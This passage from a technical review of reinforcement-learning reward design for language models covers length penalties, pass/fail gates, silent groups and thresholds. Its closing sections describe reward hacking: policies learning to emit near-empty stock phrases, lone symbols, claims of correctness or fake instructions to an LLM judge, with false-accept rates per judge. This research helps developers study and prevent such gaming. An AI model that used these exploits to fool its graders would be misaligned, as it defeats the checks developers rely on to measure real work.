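The evidence that the condition caused the gain is weaker than this suggests. Under GRPO, leaving the length reward unconditioned and lowering its weight to 0.25 gave the same 53.3 per cent on AIME with far fewer over-length answers. Conditioning improved GRPO's average accuracy only when the length weight was also lower. The AIME figures are also noisy, because the exam has only 30 problems and Liu and colleagues don't report repeated runs for maths. The averages over five benchmarks are steadier, and conditioned GDPO leads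 on them at every weight.

The weighted sum also did much less damage here than in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, where models trained on it gave nine-token guesses. A limit of 4,000 tokens is long enough for real reasoning, and this model could already solve more than half of the AIME problems. The comparison includes no run trained on correctness alone, so it doesn't show how much the length reward lowered accuracy.

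In coding, when the length reward was given only to responses that passed every test, GDPO's test-case pass rate was 1 to 3 points higher than GRPO's at similar response lengths. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and its responses exceeded the length limit less often.

### When a correct answer gets a negative advantage

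A gate can give long correct answers a negative advantage when every answer in the group is right, as the comparison of gates and sums showed. The same can happen in a mixed group, such as one with two short correct answers, one long correct answer and one wrong answer. With GDPO's conditioned reward, each short correct answer gets a total of 2, the long correct answer gets 1 and the wrong answer gets 0. The long correct answer is below the mean of 1.25, so GRPO gives it an advantage of −0.30. GDPO gives it −0.42 before scaling across the batch.

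DRPO's example applies Arora and Zanette's formula, with $\alpha = 1$, to six responses:

| Response | Reward | Advantage, correctness only | Advantage with the length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 0.73 | +1 | +1.58 |
| Right, 2,500 tokens | 0.60 | +1 | +1.14 |
| Right, 4,000 tokens | 0.20 | +1 | −0.17 |
| Three wrong answers | 0 | −1 | −0.85 |

The lengths of the correct answers have a mean of 2,833 and a standard deviation of 850, so the longest is 1.37 standard deviations above the mean. The sigmoid of 1.37 is 0.80, so that answer's reward is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. The mean reward of the whole group is 0.25, and the answer's advantage falls from 1 to −0.17, so the update makes this correct answer less likely.

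The example uses an extreme penalty. A correct answer earns more than $1 - \alpha$, and the group mean is below the share of correct answers. So no correct answer can get a negative advantage if $\alpha$ is no larger than the share of wrong answers in the group. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and eight responses, a correct answer can get a negative advantage only if seven or eight are right. *DRPO* gives a second example with $\alpha = 0.4$ and eight correct answers out of ten, in which only a 6,400-token answer gets a negative advantage (−0.02).

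At moderate penalties, this happens mainly on prompts the policy usually solves, where a developer may want shorter answers. It can't directly explain losses on hard problems, where few responses are right, although the policy may learn brevity on easy prompts and apply it to hard ones.

This fault is worse in other length rewards. ShorterBetter, an earlier method, penalizes each response for its distance from the shortest correct answer in the group. On the same ten responses, the 6,400-token correct answer gets −2.53 while the two wrong answers get about −0.3, so training discourages the correct one far more. HAPO compares each answer with the shortest correct one found so far and gives six of the eight correct answers a negative advantage.

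### Remedies that protect long correct answers

DRPO compares correct answers only with one another. Its training objective raises the probability of correct answers and, in a separate term, lowers that of wrong ones. Each correct answer gets a weight

$$\omega_i = \frac{e^{(1 - \ell_i/C)/\lambda}}{\text{mean of the same quantity over the correct answers}}$$

where $C$ is the maximum length and a smaller $\lambda$ means a stronger preference for brevity. With a maximum of 8,000 tokens and $\lambda = 0.1$, the three correct answers in the example have weights of 1.85, 0.99 and 0.15. The longest one contributes little, but its weight can never be negative.

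On a 7-billion-parameter model, DRPO cut the average response from 3,053 to 1,502 tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.6 per cent, compared with the same method without a length reward. Arora and Zanette's older formula cut it from 2,975 to 1,841 tokens and lowered accuracy by 7.1 per cent. The gap was smaller on an 8-billion-parameter model, where DRPO scored 0.30 and the older formula 0.25 on a measure that combines the change in length with a heavy penalty for lost accuracy.

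Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, keep GRPO and adjust the length weight for each group. They first estimate the length at which an answer is most likely to be right, by fitting bell curves to the lengths of all responses and of the correct ones. A correct answer loses reward only for tokens beyond that length, and a wrong answer gets no length term. The weight is then the largest that keeps every correct answer's advantage at zero or above:

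$$\Lambda = \frac{\text{share of wrong answers}}{\operatorname{mean}(r^{\text{len}}) - \min(r^{\text{len}})}$$

In DRPO's example, the estimated best length is 2,000 tokens, so the correct answers have length terms of 0, −500 and −2,000. The mean length term over all six responses is −417, which gives a weight of 0.5/1,583, or about 0.0003. The correct answers then receive rewards of 1, 0.84 and 0.37, and the group's mean reward is also 0.37. The correct answers' advantages are therefore +1.52, +1.14 and exactly 0.

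The rule does not push the policy to shorten its answers to problems it always solves, even though long reasoning is most wasteful on those problems. When every answer in a group is right, the share of wrong answers is zero, so the length weight is zero too.

SmartThinker cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average response on three maths benchmarks from 9,980 to 5,169 tokens, while accuracy rose from 60.7 to 61.9 per cent. With a fixed length weight, the average fell to 3,644 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.5 per cent. Because the two methods shortened responses by such different amounts, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of avoiding negative advantages. The headline gain, a 16.6 per cent relative improvement on AIME 2025 for a 7-billion-parameter model, amounts to seven more correct responses out of 120.

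*GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write formal proofs. When few proofs in a group are correct, the proof checker's result alone determines the sign of the advantage, and the secondary rewards for brevity and low repetition affect only its size. When the pass rate is higher, the method uses ordinary GRPO. The table compares three ways of training the same 8-billion-parameter prover. MiniF2F contains formal versions of school competition problems, and PutnamBench contains university ones.

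| Training | MiniF2F proved | MiniF2F tokens | PutnamBench solved | PutnamBench tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correctness only | 84.8% | 9,641 | 27 | 30,148 |
| GRPO, rewards added | 83.2% | 7,903 | 24 | 26,216 |
| Correctness decides the sign | 85.3% | 9,008 | 31 | 28,510 |

Adding the rewards shortened the proofs most, but the model solved fewer problems than when it was trained on correctness alone. Fixing the sign prevented that drop but also removed more than half of the reduction in length on both benchmarks. The last run used a larger share of hard training problems than the other two, which may have contributed to its lead. In the runs with added rewards, wrong proofs were also rewarded for brevity, so negative advantages for correct proofs may not be the only reason those runs did worse.

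### Length terms on wrong answers

Some developers penalize long wrong answers on purpose. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) does so because a model shouldn't waste tokens on problems it can't solve. But a model in training may need long attempts at those problems before it learns to solve them.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such penalties in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* by training Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with groups of 16. Correct answers always earned a brevity bonus of up to 0.3, and they varied the weight $\beta$ of a length term on wrong answers. The table gives results on MATH-500.

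| Weight on wrong answers | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a length term on wrong answers collapsed, even at a weight of 0.01. So did one of the two runs that applied the term only to correct answers. These five runs alone are weak evidence. If the length term on wrong answers had no effect and four of the five runs were going to collapse anyway, the survivor would be a correct-only run 40 per cent of the time. A wider tally is more convincing. All eight runs with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six that used correct-only rewards or pass/fail limits, although these rewards differed in other ways too.

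Dividing by the group's own standard deviation caps every advantage, at about 3.9 in a group of 16, so Lee and colleagues can't be right that the advantages grow without limit as wrong answers approach the same length. A better explanation is the cancellation described in "Gates and weighted sums compared in the same training runs", which gives even a tiny length term full strength when every answer in a group is wrong. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a problem the policy solves 20 per cent of the time, 2.8 per cent of groups contain no right answer. In the other groups, the length term adds weak but steady pressure.

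It is unclear whether the runs above penalized short or long wrong answers more. The printed formula subtracts $\beta(1 - \ell/L)$ from a wrong answer's reward, where $\ell$ is the response length and $L$ is the maximum length. This penalizes short wrong answers most, but the theory assumes that long ones lose most. A separate run avoids this ambiguity by subtracting $0.3\,\ell/L$ from the reward for every response, right or wrong. Its accuracy was 86.8 per cent at step 400 but 68.0 per cent at step 1,200, when responses averaged 561 tokens.

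Lee and colleagues also argue that pass/fail length limits are safe even when applied to wrong answers, because small changes in length earn no extra reward. The brevity reward in *Multi-Reward Hacking* was such a limit, and it led to collapse.

Lee and colleagues propose ACOER to prevent collapse from over-shortened correct answers. It gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers and measures length against a budget that follows the recent average. During training, the bonus's weight rises by 2 per cent at a time while accuracy holds and falls by 5 per cent when accuracy drops by more than 2 points. The trained model scored 88.4 per cent on MATH-500 with an average of 2,134 tokens. Training on correctness alone had already cut the average to 4,091 tokens at 88.8 per cent, so the length reward accounts for only part of the reduction. The ACOER result is weak evidence of stability because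 it comes from one run, and an ordinary correct-only reward also avoided collapse in one of two runs.

### What these rewards still allow

A correct-only reward can keep accuracy nearly level on ordinary problems while the model gets much worse at hard ones. The surviving correct-only run in Lee and colleagues' experiment lost 4.4 points on MATH-500 but 22 on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems:

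| Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8% | 84.4% | 5,553 | 2,255 |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4% | 70.9% | 7,958 | 4,149 |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3% | 33.2% | 9,579 | 4,767 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 10.0% | 13,298 | 8,191 |

The gate worked as designed in this run, since no wrong answer was rewarded for being short. But the policy produces few correct answers to problems it rarely solves, so most of the pressure towards brevity comes from easier problems. The remedies reduce this damage but do not remove it. ACOER matched the original model on the easiest level of MATH-500 with 79 per cent fewer tokens, but its accuracy on the hardest level fell from 78.4 to 74.6 per cent. DRPO's combined score for the 1.5-billion-parameter model was positive on school maths and negative on AIME at every setting.

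Shorter reasoning can also include less checking. Hu and colleagues had a judge classify the parts of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning on 50 problems from MATH-500, before and after SmartThinker training. Verification and explanation stayed at about 3 per cent of the reasoning, while the share spent exploring alternatives fell from 87 to 77 per cent. Since the average response on the full benchmark shrank from 5,420 to 2,645 tokens, the amount of checking probably fell by about half. Accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed, so much of the removed text may have been unnecessary. The sample doesn't isolate hard problems, where a second check is more likely to catch an error.

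Conditioned rewards can also favour guessing when answers are easy to guess. Suppose a model faces questions with four options, and careful reasoning gets 45 per cent of them right but always exceeds GDPO's length limit. Reasoning then earns 0.45 on average. A random guess is right 25 per cent of the time and earns 2 when it is, so guessing earns more, at 0.50 on average. Lowering the length weight to 0.25 reduces the average reward for guessing to 0.31, which makes reasoning the better choice. Under Arora and Zanette's formula with $\alpha = 0.2$, a guess would have to be right at least 80 per cent as often as careful reasoning to earn more.

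AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing almost never works, and results on such problems are a poor guide to multiple-choice or yes/no questions. Penalties for exceeding the maximum length increase the incentive to guess. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) applies its length term only to correct answers, but gives −1 to any response that exceeds the maximum length and 0 to a wrong answer within it. A policy that can't finish within the limit therefore gets a higher reward by stopping early with any answer, even one that is certain to be wrong.

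## What a model learns near a hard threshold

A length limit, a gate and a safety cutoff such as Llama 2's all make the reward jump when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. Verma, in *What Broke & Why*, describes a pass/fail reward as two flat plateaus with a cliff between them. Training follows gradients and a plateau has no slope, so it may seem surprising that such a reward works at all.

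### Why the jump itself does no harm

Training follows the slope of the *expected* reward, averaged over everything the policy might write:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Training treats the reward $R(y)$ as a fixed number for each response. It differentiates only the policy's probabilities, which change smoothly whatever shape the reward has.

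Suppose a response earns 1 if it has at most 4,000 tokens, and the policy's lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 4,500 and a standard deviation of 500. About 16 per cent of responses pass. If an update lowers the mean to 4,400, 21 per cent pass, and at a mean of 4,000 half of them do. Because lengths vary, the average reward rises gradually as the mean falls, even though the reward for a single response changes abruptly at the threshold.

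With a standard deviation of 50, practically nothing passes at a mean of 4,500 or 4,400, so the small improvement adds practically no reward. The expected reward is still smooth, but it is almost flat wherever the policy's outputs nearly always fall on the same side of the threshold.

### Groups with nothing to compare

In GRPO, that flatness shows up as groups in which every response passes or every response fails, so all the advantages are zero. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these silent groups. They prove that if $k$ of $G$ responses pass, the update for that prompt is

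$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions that make the passing and the failing responses more likely. In a group of eight, the multiplier is 0.50 with four passes, 0.33 with one, and 0 with none or eight.

If each response passes independently with probability $p$, a group is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$:

| Pass rate | Silent groups of 8 | Silent groups of 64 |
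|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 52.6% |

When the pass rate is 99 per cent, the lack of a learning signal mostly wastes computation, since the policy has little left to learn. At 1 per cent, the policy still has much to learn but almost never passes the gate, so the lack of signal can keep it from improving.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on each. On average, 44 per cent of groups of eight would have zero advantage, as would 17 per cent of groups of 64. The share can grow as the policy learns to solve more problems. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share rose from about 40 to 69 per cent while Qwen2.5-7B trained on a pass/fail reward, and that accuracy levelled off at the same time.

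Individual criteria in a rubric can also give no signal. In medical training runs with Qwen3-4B, *RuACT* (2026) found that 25 per cent of criteria failed for every response in the group and 36 per cent passed for every response. The group can still have non-zero advantages if its responses differ on other criteria, but the uniform criteria contribute nothing at any weight. Under a strict conjunction, a single criterion that every response fails gives them all the same reward, even if they differ on other criteria, which is why so many groups gave no signal in ProRubric's single-group variant.

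### Resampling until the group disagrees

The standard remedy comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It samples 16 responses per prompt, drops every prompt whose responses are all right or all wrong, and draws new prompts until the batch is full. The dropped prompts would have contributed nothing to the update, so the benefit comes from replacing them, which keeps the number of useful prompts constant and makes each update less noisy.

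Adding this step raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B on the 2024 AIME competition from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of the system's components. The developers added the components one after another and reported one score for each stage, so the size of the 8-point gain depends on which components were already in place. Training took about as long as without it, because the extra sampling led to faster progress per training step.

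Later variants try to avoid generating responses that will be discarded. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) predicts each prompt's success rate beforehand and keeps prompts with intermediate rates. *LEEPS* (2026) is similar but also tries prompts whose difficulty is still uncertain. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several others: GRESO skips prompts whose past rewards suggest they will produce another silent group, MT-GRPO rebalances tasks that produce silent groups at different rates, and RL-ZVP builds non-zero advantages for silent groups from the policy's uncertainty about each token.

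Selecting mixed groups also selects for the verifier's mistakes. If the policy solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, 8 per cent of groups of eight are mixed under a perfect verifier. If the verifier also passes 2 per cent of wrong answers, the share rises to 22 per cent. Resampling to fill the batch keeps false successes as readily as real ones.

### Near-equal responses on either side of the line

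A cutoff also exaggerates small differences. Take four responses with scores of 0.05, 0.149, 0.151 and 0.40, and a pass mark of 0.15.

| Score | Advantage from the score itself | Advantage from pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1.06 | −1 |
| 0.149 | −0.30 | −1 |
| 0.151 | −0.28 | +1 |
| 0.40 | +1.64 | +1 |

The two middle responses are nearly equal, but the pass/fail reward pushes one down and the other up at full strength. It also gives 0.151 and 0.40 the same reward.

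Suppose 0.149 and 0.151 are the true scores and the scorer adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The slightly worse response passes 46 per cent of the time and the slightly better one 54 per cent. If the group contains only these two responses, they get the same verdict half the time, and the policy then learns nothing from them. When the verdicts differ, the worse response is the one that passes 42 per cent of the time.

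Random errors like these mostly waste training effort, because they partly cancel over many updates. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that random flips weaken the training signal. If 15 per cent of verdicts flip in each direction, the average reward gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.70. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, flipped verdicts at random while training Qwen2.5-1.5B on school maths and dropping groups whose verdicts were all the same. Accuracy was 75.4 per cent without flips, 74.5 per cent with 5 per cent of verdicts flipped and 75.6 per cent with 15 per cent flipped. Neither noise level clearly hurt accuracy, though each was tested in only one run.

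A reward model's errors are more worrying because they follow a pattern. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a popular reward model on a question asking for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who was also a correct answer because he won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored higher than Farah, at −18.8. If a scorer gives 0.004 extra to any response with a closing summary, adding one will lift a 0.149 response over the threshold every time, and training will teach the policy to write summaries.

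Removing the cutoff doesn't always help, because GRPO's normalization also magnifies small differences when all the scores in a group are close. A group containing only 0.149 and 0.151 gets advantages of −1 and +1 even from the raw scores. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), which trains image generators, calls this an illusory advantage and attributes reward hacking to it. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) assesses each response twice and shrinks the advantages when the two assessments suggest that the score is unreliable.

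### Do responses gather just past the line?

A pass/fail reward gives no extra credit for passing comfortably, but the policy still learns to keep a margin from the cutoff because its outputs vary. If lengths have a standard deviation of 300 tokens and the limit is 4,000, a mean of 3,900 leaves 37 per cent of responses over the limit, and training keeps pushing the mean down. At a mean of 3,400, about 98 per cent of responses pass. In 83 per cent of groups of eight, every response passes and the group gives no training signal, so the mean nearly stops falling. The policy ends up with a margin of about two standard deviations. The margin would be smaller if lengths varied less, or if another reward, such as correctness, favoured longer responses.

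The clearest measurement comes from a vision model that *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) trained to draw a box around an object in a photograph. The score is the overlap between the drawn box and the correct one, from 0 to 1. Two versions received a pass/fail reward, each with a different overlap cutoff, and a third received the overlap itself as its reward. The table shows the share of test images on which each version exceeded a given overlap.

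| Training reward | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass above 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |
| Pass above 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Overlap itself | 78% | 63% | 39% |

With the cutoff at 0.5, about six in ten of the boxes that passed had an overlap between 0.5 and 0.75, compared with about two in ten for the other two rewards. Sampling more boxes per image during training didn't help, since the reward was the same for a barely acceptable box and a nearly perfect one.

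There is little direct evidence on whether language models' responses cluster just inside a hard threshold. The experiments on length limits report averages or the share of responses over the limit, not how lengths are distributed just below it. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, the nine-token guesses were far below the 200-token limit, which is evidence against clustering. Responses probably cluster near a threshold only when meeting it is hard and each further improvement is harder.

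Clustering near the cutoff matters most when the score is noisy. With noise of 0.02 and a cutoff of 0.15, a response with a true score of 0.14 passes 31 per cent of the time, and one at 0.10 passes less than 1 per cent of the time. A policy whose responses score close to the cutoff therefore produces far more false accepts than one whose responses score well above or well below it. A token count is exact, so a cluster of responses at 3,950 tokens does little harm.

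### Smooth gates and buffer zones

The remedies treat different problems:

| Remedy | Silent groups | Near-equal responses | Margin past the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth gate | Fewer | Smaller gap | Earns a little more |
| Graded credit | Fewer | Smaller gap | Earns more |
| Buffer zone | Fewer, if responses reach the buffer | Smaller gap | Earns more within the buffer |
| Moving cutoff | Fewer | Can get worse | Depends on how the line moves |
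| Measured cutoff | Little change | Fewer close to the line | No reward |

A smooth gate replaces the jump with a sigmoid, $\sigma((s-t)/T)$, where $s$ is the score, $t$ is the cutoff and $T$ sets the width of the slope. Unlike a hard threshold, it rewards a clear pass more than a marginal one. With $t = 0.15$ and $T = 0.02$, scores of 0.149 and 0.151 receive 0.49 and 0.51, while a score of 0.20 receives 0.92.

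Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested sigmoids of this kind on chat. Like the calibrated reward in Meta's CGPO, theirs is a sigmoid of the score relative to a reference response. Gemma2-2B trained with PPO reached a higher win rate with this reward than with seven other methods. Clipping the scores at one standard deviation from their mean didn't prevent hacking, and the reward kept rising while the win rate fell. The same happened with a version of the log-sigmoid that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues had found effective.

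The position of the slope also mattered. A steeper sigmoid centred 3 points above the reference gave lower win rates early and led to hacking later. A response that only equals the reference gets about 0.0001 under that formula, so the reward was nearly flat for the early policy, much as it would be under a hard cutoff that the policy rarely passed. Fu and colleagues didn't test a hard cutoff. The closest comparison is the chat experiment in "Gates and weighted sums compared in the same training runs", where a smooth product beat every hard cutoff.

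A buffer zone keeps the limit but starts a gradual penalty before it. DAPO adds the following term to a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell \le 16{,}384 \\ \dfrac{16{,}384 - \ell}{4{,}096} & \text{if } 16{,}384 < \ell \le 20{,}480 \\ -1 & \text{if } \ell > 20{,}480 \end{cases}$$

Here $\ell$ is the length in tokens, and generation stops at 20,480. A right answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through the buffer, earns 0.5. Adding the buffer raised the AIME score from 38 to 41. An earlier change had produced a larger gain, from 30 to 36, by leaving truncated responses out of the update, so the model was no longer penalized for sound reasoning that was cut off at the limit.

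### Graded credit and its main risk

Graded credit bases the reward on how good a response is instead of whether it passes. Verma recommends it when the grade measures the real goal, as overlap does for bounding boxes.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues go further and treat a graded score as a cutoff at every level. Their method, TailRL, maximizes

$$\int_0^1 \ln P(\text{score} > \tau)\, d\tau$$

In practice, TailRL splits the credit for each level equally among the responses that reach it. With scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, all four responses share the first 0.2 and get 0.05 each. The top two share the next 0.3, which brings the third response to 0.20, and the best response keeps the last 0.4 and ends with 0.60. Rare, high scores therefore count for more. On a maze task with graded rewards, TailRL learned from a starting policy that found the shortest path about once in 10,000 attempts.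 Ordinary methods failed on this task, so graded rewards alone were evidently not enough.

*RuACT* splits a rubric criterion that every response passes into finer criteria that share its weight. When every response fails a criterion, it adds the criterion to the prompt of a frozen copy of the policy and trains the policy to imitate that copy. In an untrained Qwen3-4B, stating such a criterion in the prompt raised compliance from 1 to 91 per cent, so the model could already meet the criterion but rarely did without being told. Finer criteria alone raised the average over four benchmarks from 56.5 to 57.3 per cent, and both methods together raised it to 59.1 per cent.

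The risk is that the grades separate failures by something other than quality. Yu subtracted up to 0.3 from the reward according to length, so short wrong answers scored higher than long ones. Training ran for 40 steps with three rules for dropping groups, and accuracy started at about 71.5 per cent.

| Groups dropped | Accuracy with GRPO | Accuracy without division by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
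| None | 8.0% | 71.8% |
| Those with equal total rewards | 4.0% | 74.7% |
| Those with all answers right or all wrong | 75.4% | 73.8% |

A filter that drops groups with identical total rewards can keep groups in which every answer is wrong, because the length penalty gives answers of different lengths different rewards. GRPO's normalization then turns those differences into full-sized advantages. In the published DAPO software, changing only this filter setting lowered final accuracy from 76.3 to 16.0 per cent. DAPO's own recipe filters on correctness, which also removes all-wrong groups before the length penalty can affect training through them.

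*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) found the same collapse in agents that earned a secondary reward for accurate predictions. Cutting that reward's weight tenfold didn't prevent the collapse, but removing the division by the standard deviation did. Grading doesn't always cause a collapse. Accuracy held up when Yu's penalty instead favoured long wrong answers, or wrong answers in the right format, though each version was run only once.

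### Moving the cutoff, or measuring where to put it

A cutoff can move as the policy changes so that some responses always fall on each side. *BudgetThinker* (2025) trains in stages with a different token budget in each, and finishes with a mixture of budgets. It penalizes responses on both sides of the budget, more heavily above it, which is meant to concentrate response lengths at the budget. An ordinary linear length penalty has no target length, and Liu and colleagues warn in *LACONIC* that it drives responses to be extremely short.

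Moving the threshold can replace a missing signal with an exaggerated one. A cutoff at the group's median splits a group even when all its responses are equally good. When Viswanathan and colleagues tested a median cutoff on prompts with several equally good answers, the chance of ranking a good answer clearly above a bad one fell from 99.2 to 67.6 per cent with one reward model.

Their own method clusters responses whose scores differ by less than the reward model's estimated noise and gives each cluster a whole-number reward. This kept the chance at 97.4 per cent and treated 52.5 per cent of equally good pairs as equal, up from 42.4 per cent. In training runs with Llama-3.1-8B, clustered rewards beat raw scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and were never clearly worse. One standard deviation is a small margin with only three runs per setting. In one setting,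 average maths accuracy fell from 51.6 per cent with raw scores to 33.4 per cent with clustered rewards, but this didn't count as worse because the runs varied so much.

If the cutoff is to stay fixed, Viswanathan and colleagues' theory puts it midway between the average scores of good and bad responses. A line through the middle of a cluster of equally good responses gives different verdicts to half the pairs, while a line in the gap between clusters splits none. The midpoint is too lenient when good responses are rare, however. Suppose bad responses average 0.3 and good ones 0.7, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 5 per cent of responses are good:

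| Cutoff | False accepts | False rejects | Share of passing responses that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 31% |
| 0.55 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11% |
| 0.60 | 0.1% | 15.9% | 3% |

A developer can estimate these rates from a few hundred labelled responses and choose the balance that suits the task. Once half the responses are good, only 2 per cent of those that pass at 0.50 are bad, and stricter cutoffs mostly reject good responses. The best cutoff therefore changes as the policy improves, so a developer has to label fresh responses during training to find it. There is little evidence on how much this helps.

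## How pass/fail checks are gamed

A gate, veto or filter stops other rewards from compensating for a failure only if its check detects that failure. A response that the check wrongly accepts receives all the reward that depended on passing it.

### What a false accept is worth

The table shows three rewards applied to maths answers, with a brevity reward for short ones. The gate comes from *Multi-Reward Hacking*, and the sum is scaled to the same maximum of 1.

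| Response | Correctness only | Equal sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Short and wrong, rejected by the check | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Short and wrong, accepted by the check | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When a short wrong answer fools the check, its reward rises by 0.5 under the sum and by 1 under the gate. It then also receives twice the reward of the long right answer, and many responses that fool judges are very short. A veto likewise increases the effect of a wrong verdict on the reward.

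Under GRPO, a wrong answer that passes the check gets a larger advantage on hard prompts, where fewer correct answers pass. Its advantage is +2.65 if it is the only answer in a group of eight to pass, but only +0.58 if five correct answers also pass.

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort exploits by what they target:

| Target | What the policy does | Example |
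|---|---|---|
| Surface features | Adds traits that raise scores without improving the answer | Padding or flattery |
| Shortcuts | Gets an accepted result without doing the task | Listing known labels instead of finding the rule behind them |
| The evaluator | Writes text that triggers a favourable verdict | Claiming to be correct instead of solving the problem |
| The environment | Changes the tests, logs or tools | Editing a test file |

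An accurate correctness gate blocks most gaming of surface features, because a padded wrong answer still fails. It protects less well against the other three kinds of gaming.

### How many exploits earn a reward

Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the check accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two rates into a number they call *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step:

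$$E = N \times p \times f$$

$N$ is the number of responses sampled per step, $p$ is the share of responses that use the exploit, and $f$ is the share of those that the check wrongly accepts. The next table uses 256 responses per step, as in their experiments, but the rates are invented. The last column assumes that exposure stays constant.

| Exploit | Share of responses | Wrongly accepted | Rewarded per step | Steps to 300 rewards |
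|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, often accepted | 4% | 60% | 6.1 | 49 |
| Rare, nearly always accepted | 0.3% | 90% | 0.7 | 434 |
| Common, rarely accepted | 4% | 1% | 0.1 | 2,930 |

The judge's second flaw is the worst, but the policy would probably exploit the first one much earlier. Exposure rises during training because each reward for the exploit makes the policy use it more often.

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems for 300 steps, with a language-model judge as the only reward. The judge could see the reference answer. They tracked 14 kinds of non-answer, such as lone symbols, random characters, bare claims of correctness and text posing as instructions to the judge. The original model almost never wrote any of these, with only 19 cases in 174,760 responses. Even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step, so 300 rewards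 would take more than 10,000 steps. (A larger batch would contain more exploits, but each would also count for less in the averaged update.)

The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model to produce each kind of non-answer at a chosen rate before reinforcement learning began. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 runs, which covered seven judges. They also did six runs with only two exploits each, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. The table shows how often each measure identified the exploit that took hold first.

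| Measure taken before training | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Two-exploit runs (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
| Judge's false accept rate alone | 6 | 2 |
| Policy's rate of producing it alone | 2 | 4 |

No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. Each exploit that did take hold had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by then. But on problems that the original model usually solved, even exploits with exposures as high as 9.4 never spread. Every case of exploitation came from training on hard problems, where an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage.

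A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One judge was 97.9 per cent accurate, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was only 93.3 per cent accurate, but the policy exploited it in just one of three runs. The fine-tuned judge accepted a single symbol as an answer on 63 per cent of problems, compared with 13 per cent for the original model.

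Exposure predicts only which exploit the policy adopts first. In four of the two-exploit runs, the exploit adopted first had the lower false accept rate, and in three of those four the other exploit later replaced it. Once nearly every response in a group uses the first exploit, another exploit can gain an advantage only if the judge accepts it more often.

These results come from one small policy that the researchers had trained to cheat. They show which known exploit spreads first once the policy produces it, but they are weaker evidence of how a policy would discover a new one.

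### From stock phrases to fluent wrong answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) made this weakness widely known. The work began with a failed training run in which the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write phrases that normally introduce a solution, with no solution after them, and the judge accepted these even though it had the reference answer. The researchers then tested ten near-empty responses on a range of judges. The table gives false accept rates on one set of general questions.

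| Judge | Average over ten responses | Worst response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |

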